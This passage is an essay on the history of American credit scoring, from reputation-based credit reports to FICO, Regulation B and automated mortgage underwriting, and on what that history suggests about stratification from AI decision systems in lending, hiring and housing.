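# What the history of credit scoring predicts about stratification from AI decision systems

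## From loan officers to credit scores and AI screening

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their chance of falling seriously behind on a debt. Scoring companies compute it from a credit report, the file that a credit bureau keeps on a person's debts and payment history. American lenders have used statistical scores for about half a century to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Insurers, landlords and employers also use credit data.

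Companies now use AI decision systems, software that relies on a learned model to decide, rank or recommend who gets a loan, a job, a home or an insurance policy. Some sociologists, including Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, argue that such systems place people in positions of advantage or disadvantage across many markets. If a bad position also makes a better one harder to reach, the result would be stratification, a lasting division of society into layers with unequal chances in life. Most AI decision systems are too new to show such effects, but credit scoring has been in use for decades, so its history bears on this argument. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) calls credit scoring "the paradigmatic example of algorithmic governance."

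### Credit as a judgment of character

Lenders originally judged a borrower by reputation. Trainor (2015), in *The Long, Twisted History of Your Credit Score*, describes eighteenth-century country storekeepers who got loans by asking well-regarded neighbors to vouch for them. In 1841 the merchant Lewis Tappan, who had lost money in the panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency, which gathered reports on businesspeople from correspondents around the country and compiled them in ledgers in New York. The correspondents were mostly white men, and their reports included their prejudices as well as facts. One in Buffalo told subscribers to be careful in large transactions with Jews. Subscribers also found it hard to make decisions from the reports, and by 1864 the agency had settled on a rating of letters and numbers.

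Credit for ordinary consumers followed a similar course a few decades later. Department stores and mail-order companies sold to people they did not know, and in the 1870s and 1880s merchants began to share lists of customers who had failed to pay. Independent businessmen opened the first consumer credit bureaus at about the same time. According to Kiviat, the bureaus' agents asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling. They sold what they learned to landlords and employers as well as to shops, so credit files were used outside lending before credit scores existed.

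In a store, a credit manager decided who got credit after interviewing applicants and noting their dress and bearing. The historian Josh Lauer told Webb-Orenstein (2017), in *Democratizing Credit*, that these managers saw their work as an art that depended on experience and intuition. This left a great deal of room for discrimination. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) notes that managers could turn people away for their race or sex, and women for their marital status. But Lauer also points out that applicants who had fallen behind because of an illness or a lost job could explain this to the manager, whereas a score includes none of that context.

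### Scorecards for sale

Retailers began to replace interviews with points systems in the 1930s. The Chicago mail-order company Spiegel and a few others gave applicants points for occupation, income, neighborhood, marital status and race, and offered credit to those whose total passed a threshold. The designers chose these attributes partly as signs of moral fiber, so they built existing beliefs into the scores. Kiviat cites a system that, as late as the early 1970s, still gave 7 points to white applicants, 4 to Hispanic applicants and none to Black applicants.

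A statistical approach appeared in 1941 in a study by David Durand, a doctoral student working for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He took installment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies, divided them into good and bad ones, and looked for the borrower traits that best separated the two groups. The size of the down payment mattered more than income, and women were better risks than men. The findings interested academics, but lenders mostly ignored them.

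William Fair and Earl Isaac, two specialists in applying mathematics to practical decisions, eventually persuaded lenders to use scoring. They founded Fair, Isaac and Company (today FICO) in California in 1956. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), which draws on interviews with former staff, reports that the firm wrote to fifty large consumer lenders to explain its idea and received one reply, from a finance company called American Investment. By 1958 Fair, Isaac had installed its first scorecards there. A scorecard is a scoring model that gives points for each attribute and adds them up, and at that time it was a printed card. Clerks in small-town loan offices had no calculators and no training in statistics, so the method had to work by addition alone.

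Most of the work of building a scorecard went into preparing the data. Fair, Isaac's analysts traveled to loan offices with microfilm cameras and photographed handwritten payment records page by page. Women working at home then translated the records into machine-readable codes for a few cents per file. Lenders also differed on what counted as a bad loan, since one might worry about a single missed payment and another only about three months without payment. Poon puts the cost of developing a card at roughly $32,000, and each card applied only to the lender whose records had gone into it. An applicant's estimated risk therefore depended on which lender's past customers served as the comparison. Each card also reflected its lender's earlier decisions about whom to approve, since only people who had received loans could appear in the records as good or bad borrowers.

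Credit managers disliked the whole idea. Adding up a person's creditworthiness sounded to them, Lauer says, like gambling odds.

### The two federal laws

Scoring needed computerized records, which arrived in the 1960s. Credit Data Corporation, a California bureau, computerized its Los Angeles files in 1965. Three years later, its president told a House subcommittee that the company had records on 20 million Americans and could retrieve any of them in two minutes. Bureaus also adopted standard codes, such as those for payments 30, 60 or 90 days late, and dropped much of the information they could not code. The privacy scholar Alan Westin warned in 1968 that people would no longer be able to escape their past.

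Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which governs the companies that compile reports on people and those who use the reports. The Act specifies the purposes for which a bureau may supply a report, including insurance and employment. It gives people a way to dispute errors and requires companies to notify anyone they refuse because of a report. It also placed extra restrictions on reports drawn from interviews, the credit manager's traditional material, and in this respect it already favored coded data over opinion.

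The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 dealt with discrimination in lending. As amended, it forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. The Federal Reserve wrote the rule that applies the Act, known as Regulation B. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has since taken over most of this work, removed the rule's provisions on disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, with effect from July 2026, as Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports.)

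Regulation B sorts every method of evaluating applicants into one of two categories. To count as an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022), a system has to meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
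2. Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down losses from bad debts.
3. Its developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it from time to time and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

Anything else is a "judgmental system," whether it consists of a manager's intuition or of a points table that somebody made up.

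The definition had a narrower legal effect than a general government endorsement of scoring. The trade site BankersOnline explains that the drafters needed it to govern how a scoring system may consider an applicant's age. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) also ties the soundness test to the use of age. Meeting the four conditions did not show that a lender's system was free of discrimination.

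The rule had a broader effect because it contrasted scoring with human judgment. Regulators presented scoring as consistent and free of human prejudice, and Kiviat argues that this pushed lenders toward scores as a defense against accusations of discrimination. A bank that used a scorecard could show that it gave the same points for the same answers and did not score race or sex, whereas a bank that relied on loan officers had to answer for each officer's private judgments. It was less obvious, and harder to determine, whether the remaining items on the scorecard carried some of the same information as race and sex.

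It is difficult to say how much of scoring's success the law explains, because lenders also had a financial reason to adopt it. In the early 1970s Bank of America needed about a week to decide on a credit card application. A scoring system is expensive to build, but applying it to a few million cases costs little more than applying it to a few hundred. By the end of the decade most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers had scoring systems, according to the Federal Reserve, but Bill Fair told Congress in 1979 that scoring figured in only 20 to 30 percent of credit decisions.

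### One score for every lender

Until then, each score was specific to one lender and one group of customers. Fair, Isaac began to change this with PreScore, which used only the credit report. Banks wanted it so they could choose people to mail credit card offers to before anyone had applied. The company first made a separate version for each client and later a generic one that ran on the credit bureaus' computers. Meanwhile, according to a 2017 article in Financial History, a handful of computerized bureaus were buying up hundreds of local ones. This left three national bureaus, now called Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

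Fair, Isaac's generic scores had competitors, such as the MDS Bankruptcy Score, which the Federal Reserve dates to 1987. But the general FICO score of 1989, which lenders could buy off the shelf, became the standard, and by 1991 the company had a version at each of the three bureaus. Although the versions differ in their data and formulas, Fair, Isaac scaled them so that a given number stood for the same level of risk at every bureau, a decision Poon considers very important. A custom scorecard had measured an applicant against one lender's past customers, but once every lender could buy what looked like the same number, risk began to look like a property of the person.

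The FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850, ranks people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent on any of their accounts, typically over the next 18 to 24 months. Serious delinquency usually means a payment is at least 90 days overdue. Fair Isaac attributes about 35 percent of the score's predictive accuracy to payment history, 30 percent to indebtedness, 15 percent to the length of credit history, and 10 percent each to the types of credit used and to new borrowing. According to the company's figures, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people with scores below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among people with scores of 760 or above.

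Credit scores don't include income or occupation. In Kiviat's view, this omission made it easier to believe that scores measure people's behavior rather than their social position. That belief matters for the argument about stratification because people with secure jobs and family money find it easier to behave in ways that raise their scores.

Mortgage lenders adopted scores later than card issuers did, under pressure from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. In July 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders to add bureau scores to their usual review of a borrower's credit history and to look hardest at applicants with poor scores. Its senior vice president Ann Schnare, interviewed in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, gave consistency, fairness and lower costs as the benefits. Fannie Mae then sent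 lenders its own eight-page letter. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, written at the time, reports that Fannie Mae encouraged scores and left a requirement for later, though some later accounts say both companies required a score for every application from 1995. The article also reports that critics feared scoring would lead to more rejections of minority applicants, but that nobody yet had hard evidence on this.

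Encouragement was enough to get lenders to use scores, because a lender that could not sell its loans to these two buyers had few alternatives. Bhide (2017) argues more generally that lenders came to rely on scores because of American rules as well as the merits of the technique. By 2007 Fair Isaac estimated that its scores were used in more than 75 percent of new mortgages. The arrangement has been hard to change. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (April 2026) announced the first new score models for these mortgages in decades, but Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* keeps lenders outside a limited rollout on the Classic FICO score.

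*The Ambition of Credit Scoring* (Lazarus 2012) explains that in France, each bank computes scores for its own use, and the data protection agency prohibits banks from sharing them. Statistical scoring can therefore exist without a score that follows a person from lender to lender, which is a feature of how the United States organized its market.

### How a scorecard works

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three items and lends to anyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. An applicant with some missed payments, low credit card balances and a short credit history might score as follows.

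| Item | Possible points | Applicant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 0 to 50 | 20 |
| Use of available credit | 0 to 30 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 0 to 20 | 5 |
| Total | 0 to 100 | 50 |

The total is ten points short of the cutoff, so the lender refuses the loan. The good result on use of available credit made up for only part of the weak payment history. Loan officers often required applicants to pass each test separately, and an officer might have rejected this applicant at the first missed payment without considering anything else.

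The points come from a statistical analysis of earlier borrowers. A developer takes a large sample of credit reports, checks what happened to the same people 18 to 24 months later, and marks each case as good or bad. The traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 bad cases. The developer then usually fits a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds (the number of good cases for each bad one) as a sum of contributions from the attributes. Because adding logarithms multiplies the odds, each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor. Finally, the developer tests the model on cases held back from the analysis and drops items that do not help predict them. According to the Federal Reserve, a typical model has eight to fifteen items.

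Suppose in this example that every ten points double the odds of repayment, and that people who score 60, the cutoff, repay at odds of 20 to 1. People who score 50, as this applicant did, then repay at odds of 10 to 1, so ten out of every eleven of them would have paid. About 9 percent fall seriously behind, compared with about 5 percent of those at the cutoff. Lazarus stresses that a score places a person in a group with an expected rate of failure and does not predict what that person will do.

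This way of reading a score is fair to everyone in the group only if the score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same delinquency rate whatever their group. Schnare made a similar claim for Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system in the interview with American Banker, calling it equally predictive for Black, Hispanic and white borrowers, but she gave no figures.

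The lender's managers, rather than the scoring formula, decide where to put the cutoff and whether to refuse low scorers or charge them more. They can also choose a different outcome to predict. Kiviat notes that lenders have increasingly scored customers for profitability since the mid-1990s, and a borrower who occasionally pays late can score very well on that measure because of the fees.

### Machine learning and general-purpose models

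A conventional scorecard predicts one stated outcome from about a dozen items. A scoring company or the lender sets the points for each item, the credit bureaus hold most of the data, and the lender sets the cutoff. Anyone who has the scorecard and the applicant's file can recalculate the score.

Machine-learning models usually predict the same kind of outcome as simple scorecards, such as default. The developer supplies examples of past borrowers with perhaps thousands of variables, and an algorithm searches for the combinations that predict best. A missed payment on a simple scorecard subtracts the same number of points whatever else is in the file, but its effect in a machine-learning model can depend on hundreds of other entries, so no short table of points can describe the model.

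These models also use a wider range of data. Kiviat lists bank balances, rent and phone bills, employment history and, more surprisingly, college major, social media connections, the time of day people make calls, and whether they fill in forms in capital letters. Much of this reflects social position and habits, which bureau scores had largely left out. The lender or an outside vendor controls the model by choosing which outcome it predicts, what data it uses and when to retrain it. The line between these models and older scores is blurred, since VantageScore 4.0, a FICO rival owned by the three bureaus, already uses some machine learning. Employers and landlords can apply the same technique, but they have to choose a different outcome, such as how long an employee stays or whether a tenant pays the rent, and that choice defines what they mean by a good employee or tenant.

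Developers train general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and then to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automated checks rate highly. Although this training does not aim to predict repayment, a lender can give such a model an application, describe the sort of borrower it wants in ordinary words, and ask for a recommendation. An employer can do the same with résumés.

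The model's input is whatever the user provides, which might include a bank statement or a letter about a divorce. Its answer also draws on associations in the training text about names, neighborhoods or schools, which no user can list. The developer controls the model and may replace it with a new version, while the user controls the instruction and decides what to do with the answer. If asked, the model will produce a number between 300 and 850, but that number doesn't correspond to any known rate of delinquency until somebody compares the model's answers with borrowers' later repayment.

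Under Regulation B's old categories, a machine-learning model built on a lender's own repayment records could meet the four conditions for a statistically sound system. A general-purpose model that follows a lender's written instructions would seem to fail at least two of them, because its developer neither derived it from a comparison of good and bad borrowers nor built it to evaluate credit. On the wording of the definition, it is a judgmental system, the same category as a credit manager's decisions. A lender that fitted the model's answers to its own loan records and validated the result would have a better case for meeting the conditions.

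Like a credit manager, and unlike a scorecard, a general-purpose model can consider an applicant's account of an illness or a lost job. In both cases, outsiders also have no table of points to check the decision against. But a credit manager judged the customers of one store, while thousands of companies can use the same model to judge their applicants.

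## What scoring did to access and prices

The best argument for credit scoring is that it let lenders accept more people. Loan officers turned away many applicants who would have repaid, sometimes out of prejudice and sometimes because they judged risk badly. Scoring was cheaper and more accurate, so lenders could find these people and lend to them at a profit. If this account is right, replacing human judgment with AI systems might also widen access to jobs and homes. Good evidence supports parts of the account, but the predictions that brought in new borrowers also changed what everyone paid, and some borrowers ended up worse off.

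### Two effects of a better prediction

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of equal size, needs to earn 5 percent to cover its costs, and recovers nothing when a borrower defaults. Half of its customers are in a safer group with a 2 percent default rate and half are in a riskier group with a 10 percent default rate, but the lender can't tell them apart. It charges them all 11.7 percent interest, which lets it break even at their average default rate of 6 percent. It refuses all applicants with a short credit history because 18 percent of them would default.

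The lender then starts to use a score that separates safer from riskier people in both pools.

| Applicants | Default rate | Before the score | Break-even rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers, safer half | 2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Existing customers, riskier half | 10% | 11.7% | 16.7% |
| Short history, safer half | 6% | Refused | 11.7% |
| Short history, riskier half | 30% | Refused | 50%, so still refused |

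The safer applicants with short histories, whom defenders of scoring have in mind, can now borrow. The riskier existing customers now pay five percentage points more, although their behavior has not changed.

Competition may force the lender to split its rate. A competitor using the same score can offer the safer customers 8 percent, and once they leave, 11.7 percent no longer covers the losses on those who stay. Risk-based pricing, the practice of charging people different interest rates according to their predicted risk, therefore tends to spread once lenders can predict risk cheaply. The Federal Reserve, in its 2007 report to Congress, counted this as a gain in fairness and efficiency because safe borrowers stop subsidizing risky ones. Risk-based pricing also makes people already in financial difficulty pay more to borrow.

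More accurate scoring increases the number of loans only if the newly accepted outnumber the newly refused, as the Federal Reserve pointed out. Nobody in the example loses access, but a score can also show that some existing customers are too risky at any rate the lender can charge. The effect of lower costs is easier to predict, since lenders usually pass some of the savings on to borrowers. According to one estimate submitted to the Federal Reserve, automated underwriting had cut the cost of making a mortgage by as much as half, or about $1,500.

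### Scores against human underwriters

In most direct comparisons, scoring did better than human judgment. In one controlled experiment that the Federal Reserve described, a large card issuer's scoring system approved 15 percent more applicants than its judgmental methods did, and after two years the default rate was 11 percent lower. Fair Isaac claimed that lenders who switched to scoring commonly reduced their losses by 20 to 30 percent, or accepted 20 to 30 percent more applicants without any rise in the loss rate. Fair Isaac sells scores, and most lenders kept their results private, so the public record may contain more successes than failures. These tests also compared scoring alone with judgment alone and did not examine loan officers who use scores, as those at many lenders do.

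The most detailed mortgage evidence comes from Freddie Mac, which introduced its automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, in 1995. Gates, Perry and Zorn published the study in 2002, and *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reproduced its results. The study covered nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender had made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing program. Human underwriters had rated each loan "accept" or "caution." The researchers ran the same loans through emulated versions of Loan Prospector and followed the borrowers' payments until 2001. The table shows delinquency, defined as payments at least 90 days late, relative to a sample average of 1.

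| Loan Prospector's rating | Underwriters' rating | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

When the underwriters and the software disagreed, the software was right much more often. Overall, the loans that the underwriters had accepted went bad at about the average rate for the whole sample, so their ratings were almost no help in predicting which of these lower-income borrowers would pay.

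The 1995 version of Loan Prospector was more accurate than the human underwriters and also stricter. It accepted about 45 percent of the loans, while the underwriters accepted about 52 percent. The 2000 version accepted about 87 percent. Some of that increase came from better prediction, which let Freddie Mac accept more people safely if its managers chose to. But some must have come from a decision to take more risk, because the delinquency rate among accepted loans rose from about a fifth of the average to about 70 percent of it. Similarly, among low- and moderate-income households in Freddie Mac's 2002 applications, the 1995 version would have accepted about 52 percent, and the 2002 version accepted 83 percent.

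There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Three Freddie Mac employees wrote the 2003 paper, and the company had promised Congress that its system would be good for borrowers. The comparison also covers only loans that were made, so it leaves out everyone the lender refused outright.

*The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review* (Collins, Harvey and Nigro, 2002), by contrast, studied one bank that combined a custom scoring model with human review. According to Gates and colleagues, it found that applying the model strictly would have led to more denials among low- and moderate-income households, because reviewers had been approving applicants the model would have rejected. Automated systems were widespread by 2002, though. Lenders made about two-thirds of all home mortgages that year through Freddie Mac's system, Fannie Mae's or one of their own,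 according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

### A car lender before and after

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied what an auto finance company did with a new credit score. The company sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. The average applicant had a household income of about $28,000, and almost a third of applicants had no bank account. Until June 2001, dealers assessed applicants informally, without looking at their credit bureau histories, and required a down payment of at least $600 from everyone. The company then introduced its own scoring system. Einav and colleagues compared 2000 with the twelve months from July 2001.

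The company had little room to raise interest rates, which were already close to 30 percent and near the legal limits, so it varied the down payment and the loan size instead. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants, many of whom had very little cash. Before scoring, almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car, and afterwards fewer than half as many did. Among high-risk applicants who bought, the default rate fell from 70 to 62 percent, and the company's profit per loan rose by about $1,200.

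Low-risk applicants bought cars about as often as before, but the company now offered them larger loans and better cars. These cars cost the company $431 more on average, and it charged buyers $1,125 more for them. The company kept much of the benefit through these higher markups, and its profit per low-risk loan rose by about $1,060.

Overall, the share of applicants who bought a car fell from 43 to 37 percent. Scoring therefore reduced access at this company, at least in the first year, while making lending considerably more profitable. It is less clear whether the excluded applicants were worse off. Before scoring, seven in ten high-risk buyers defaulted, and a buyer who defaults usually loses both the car and the money already paid. Some applicants who could not raise the new down payment avoided that loss, while others missed the chance to buy a car they would have paid off.

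The study has no comparison group of dealers that continued without scores, and the economy weakened during the period. But controlling for local unemployment and house prices made the estimated gains in profit per loan slightly larger, and purchases by high-risk applicants fell at every dealership.

In the 2009 draft, Einav and colleagues found little evidence that scoring had narrowed the differences in profit between dealerships. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (The RAND Journal of Economics, 2013), reports that scoring did narrow them, and suggests that the score may have made up for poor local information at some dealerships. If so, how much a business gains from a score depends on how well its staff judged borrowers before they had it.

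### From a house rate to individual prices

Until the early 1990s many conventional lenders posted a single "house rate" for each type of loan and refused most high-risk applicants. In *Risk-based pricing of interest rates for consumer loans*, Edelberg (2006) measured how quickly this changed, using the Federal Reserve's national survey of household finances from 1983 to 1998. The survey didn't record credit scores, so Edelberg estimated each household's chances of bankruptcy and of late payment from its income, debts and other characteristics. Edelberg then tested whether interest rates rose more steeply with these risks on loans made from 1995 onwards.

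The extra interest that borrowers paid for each additional percentage point in the probability of bankruptcy tripled for first mortgages, doubled for car loans and rose almost sixfold for second mortgages. (*Risk-based Pricing of Interest Rates in Household Loan Markets*, a 2003 working paper, reports in its main text that the figure for first mortgages a little more than doubled.) The price of risk also rose for credit cards. It did not change significantly for education loans or miscellaneous consumer loans, which lenders less often bundled and sold to investors. Edelberg suggests that pressure from those investors helped spread risk-based pricing.

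The winners and losers match the worked example fairly well:

- **Low-risk households** paid relatively less for credit, and their borrowing grew the most.
- **Very high-risk households** were more likely to get a loan at all, especially one secured on a house or car, though at a high price.
- **High-risk households** that could already borrow at the house rate faced larger premiums and cut back or increased their borrowing by less.

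Edelberg estimated that risk-based pricing could explain between a quarter and three-quarters of the growth in average debt for some types of secured loan. For mortgages, it accounts for a little over $7,000 of the actual increase of about $30,000 in the model. These estimates rely on comparing loans made before and after a cutoff date, so other changes around that time could have affected them. Regulators began to enforce lending obligations in poorer neighborhoods more strictly in 1995, and Edelberg acknowledges that the same pattern could have appeared if attitudes to debt changed differently across risk groups.

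Wider access to credit helps borrowers only if the loans are useful to them. Kiviat points out that once lenders could price risk, they stopped avoiding high-risk borrowers and started to seek them out. Investors who bought bundles of subprime mortgages in the early 2000s also took credit scores as evidence that someone had measured the risk properly. When conditions changed, the scores failed to predict how those loans would perform. Loan approval statistics count a subprime mortgage as access whether the borrower repays it or defaults.

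### Whether the gaps closed

Scoring could have increased lending overall without helping the people who previously had the least access. To check, the Federal Reserve compared every wave of the same household survey from 1983 to 2004. Over that period, the share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose by at least 25 percentage points in every racial and ethnic group. Card companies mailed 1.1 billion offers in 1990 and 5.2 billion in 2004, mostly to people they had selected by score.

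The researchers then asked how many Black and Hispanic families would have had each kind of debt if they had borrowed like white families of the same age, income and marital status. Most of the adjusted gaps had changed only slightly or had widened. Differences between lower- and middle-income families also grew for many kinds of debt. The researchers concluded that scoring had probably made credit more available and affordable, but found very little evidence that groups with historically low borrowing had gained more than others.

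This is weak evidence in either direction. The survey measured people's debts, which depend on what they wanted to borrow as well as on what lenders offered. Large lenders had already begun scoring before 1983. Courts and states were also relaxing limits on card interest rates, and banks were expanding across state lines. The Federal Reserve assembled a much larger dataset, the credit records of 301,536 people, but these came from 2003 and 2004, when there was no unscored market left for comparison. It is plausible that scoring widened access for the population as a whole, but the claim that it made access more equal lacks support.

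### People with nothing to score

In the worked example, the score could help applicants with short histories only because their files contained information that separated the safer half from the riskier half. A lender has no such information about a person with no credit record, and very little about a person with a thin file, meaning a credit report with too little history to support a precise score. The Federal Reserve cited industry estimates from 2007, rough and now dated, that between 35 and 50 million Americans fell into these two groups. The groups included many young adults, recent immigrants and recently divorced or widowed people, as well as people who used pawnshops and payday lenders.

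A loan officer could learn about applicants without credit files by asking them questions, but a lender that selects people by score leaves them off its mailing list. Collecting more information may be worth the cost for a mortgage or a car loan, but it often isn't for a small loan. The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants who did have files repaid somewhat better than their scores implied, apparently because their short records resembled those of young people, who repay less reliably.

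Blattner and Nelson (2021) show in *How Costly is Noise?* that lenders are generally more uncertain about the default risk of historically underserved groups. This uncertainty can do harm even if the scores are right on average. A lender that can't identify the reliable people in a group has to treat them like the group's average member, so it refuses or overcharges some who would have repaid.

A better formula can only partly make up for missing data. Fair Isaac estimated that one redesigned score increased the proportion of people with little or no credit history whom it could score by only about 2 percent. Adding information such as rent and utility payments helps more, which is the main reason to think that AI systems with broader data could reach people whom credit scores missed. These systems could also use that data to divide existing borrowers into finer price groups, which may produce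 pricing disparities between protected groups.

### AI in place of a human judge

People who compare AI with human decisions need to know how good the human decisions are. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost lender in Britain that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. Some examiners were more lenient than others, so the researchers could estimate how much profit the lender made on borderline applicants, those whom only a lenient examiner would approve. If borderline immigrants bring in more profit than other borderline applicants, examiners must be holding immigrants to a higher standard.

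The examiners' decisions were biased against immigrants and older applicants when measured by long-run profit, but not when measured by the short-run results the company used to evaluate them. The examiners seem to have done what the company rewarded. Software trained to predict the same short-run results could therefore reproduce the bias, while software trained on long-run profit might remove it.

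Under the pandemic-era Paycheck Protection Program, private lenders decided which small businesses to serve, but the US government guaranteed the loans, so default risk played no part. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms relied disproportionately on automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial animosity. When conventional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms, partly because automation removed human discretion, but also because it made very small loans worth processing and let banks serve customers farther away. The software processed applications and did not have to predict who would repay, so the study shows how automation can reduce the effects of prejudice and the costs of lending, but has little bearing on errors in prediction.

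*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to receive an offer, start work and still be in the job a month later. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. The AI only gathered information for them, which is closer to adding data to a thin credit file than to replacing the loan officer.

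The effect of any such system on a gap between groups depends on what it replaces. For example, a model might approve 75 percent of applicants from one group and 60 percent from another, a gap of 15 points. If it replaces staff who approved 70 and 50 percent, it narrows the gap by 5 points and approves more people from both groups. If it replaces staff who approved 72 and 66 percent, it widens the gap by 9 points.

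This also limits how far the favorable record from credit applies to AI. Many of scoring's measured gains came from replacing underwriters who judged poorly, as in the Freddie Mac sample. Most large American lenders made that change decades ago, so a bank that adopts machine learning today is usually replacing a scorecard and probably has less to gain. Many employers and landlords still rely on people's judgment, so they have more to gain from a good model. But they often have no reliable record of how well their staff chose, and without one they cannot tell whether the model has improved access or reduced it.

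## Whether people with low scores form a social class

Under risk-based pricing, people with low credit scores clearly have worse prospects as borrowers. Calling them a social class is a stronger claim, and testing it requires a definition of class.

### Class as a position in a market

Many sociologists follow Karl Marx in defining classes by their role in production, as business owners or workers. Max Weber defined class more broadly. He wrote that a class exists when a number of people share "a specific causal component of their life chances." Their class situation depends on what property they own and what services they can sell, so Weber calls it "ultimately market situation." *Classification situations* (Fourcade and Healy 2013) starts from this passage.

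People can share a class situation without knowing it. Wright (2002), in *The Shadow of Exploitation in Weber’s Class Analysis*, explains that members of a class in Weber's sense need not share an identity or act together, but what they have in common must be a cause of their life chances. Drivers of old cars have worse life chances on average than drivers of new ones, but the age of the car does little to produce the difference, so it is only an indicator of their class situation. A credit score could also be an indicator rather than a cause.

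In *Social Stratification and Class Structure*, Weber uses "social class" for something larger, a set of class positions among which people move easily within a lifetime or from one generation to the next. If office clerks often become shop managers and their children often become clerks, both jobs belong to one social class. Where such movement is rare, there is a boundary between classes.

### The argument that scores create classes

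Fourcade and Healy argue that scoring now produces a new kind of class situation. They call it a classification situation, meaning a position in a market that a person gets from a category or score and that affects their life chances. Their argument has five premises.

1. Classes can form in any market that matters for people's life chances, including markets where people buy or borrow. Weber himself mentioned creditors and debtors.
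2. Companies now sort people by formal procedures, using individual records and statistical models, and they do so for profit.
3. This sorting lets companies admit people they used to exclude and then offer them different terms.
4. The terms affect how people's lives go. Those who get bad terms because they are risky are more likely to remain risky.
5. The resulting positions overlap with existing social groups but do not simply copy them.

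They conclude that classification situations "may have become the engine of modern class situations."

There is good evidence that companies admitted more people and then treated them differently. According to Fourcade and Healy, the share of households in the bottom fifth of incomes with some kind of bank account rose from 56 to 75 percent between 1989 and 2007. Payday lenders, who make short-term loans against the next paycheck, require a bank account, so wider access to banking gave them more potential customers. The number of payday loan stores grew from about 2,000 in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. Their loans typically carried annual interest of more than 400 percent.

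Fourcade and Healy describe three experiences of credit that go with these positions. People at the bottom borrow at very high cost to cover necessities. People in the middle watch their scores and take on debt to buy homes or keep up with richer neighbors. Lenders compete for people at the top, who can use cheap loans to buy more assets. Below all three is a group that Fourcade and Healy call the "Lumpenscoretariat," mostly poor people who have no score or one so low that it only keeps them out.

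These positions matter more in some countries than in others. Americans often borrow for needs that a more generous welfare state would cover, such as medical bills and child care. When Fourcade and Healy wrote, the United States had about 5.2 personal credit cards per adult, and France had about 0.17. A low score would affect a person's life less in a country where people borrow less and get more from the state.

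The claim that scores create new positions is the hardest to support. Fourcade and Healy point out that records of credit behavior predict outcomes far better than race or education do. This accuracy alone does not show that scoring has divided people in a new way, because a more precise measure of existing advantages would also predict repayment better.

### From credit scores to an ordinal society

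*Seeing like a market* (Fourcade and Healy, 2017) extended the argument from credit to digital records in general. It introduced the term "eigencapital," or "übercapital," for the advantage a person gains from being ranked well in such records. The idea adapts the work of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who treated education and social connections as forms of capital alongside money. A person with a long record of reliable payments and good customer ratings has a lot of eigencapital.

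Eigencapital is a resource that belongs to the person, whereas a classification situation depends on what a company can gain from that person. Someone with a gambling problem may have very little eigencapital, but companies will pay a good deal for a list of such people. A low position therefore doesn't always lead to exclusion, but can instead attract sellers whose products make the person worse off.

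Fourcade and Healy also argue that people feel they deserve these positions, because the records appear to measure their own conduct. Their 2024 book, *The Ordinal Society*, treats ranking as the organizing principle of contemporary life. According to *Every Relevant Detail* in the Michigan Law Review, the book describes a society ordered by "rationalized stratification," in which measurement and ranking create social layers and justify them.

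Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, raises two objections to the book. The first is that a credit card company and a university need to know different things about people, so they have little reason to use the same measure, whereas the book suggests that many kinds of digital record are merging into a single ranking. Chorev sees little evidence of such a ranking outside China. The second is that the book presents the ordinal society as new, which ought to produce new inequalities, but much of its criticism is that digital systems reproduce or enlarge old ones.

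People with low scores could be a class under Weber's definition, but they are unlikely to organize as workers have done. *Tales of light and darkness* (Fourcade and Healy 2025), a reply to other reviewers, argues that ranking systems push people to improve their own positions, which makes solidarity harder to build.

### Four tests

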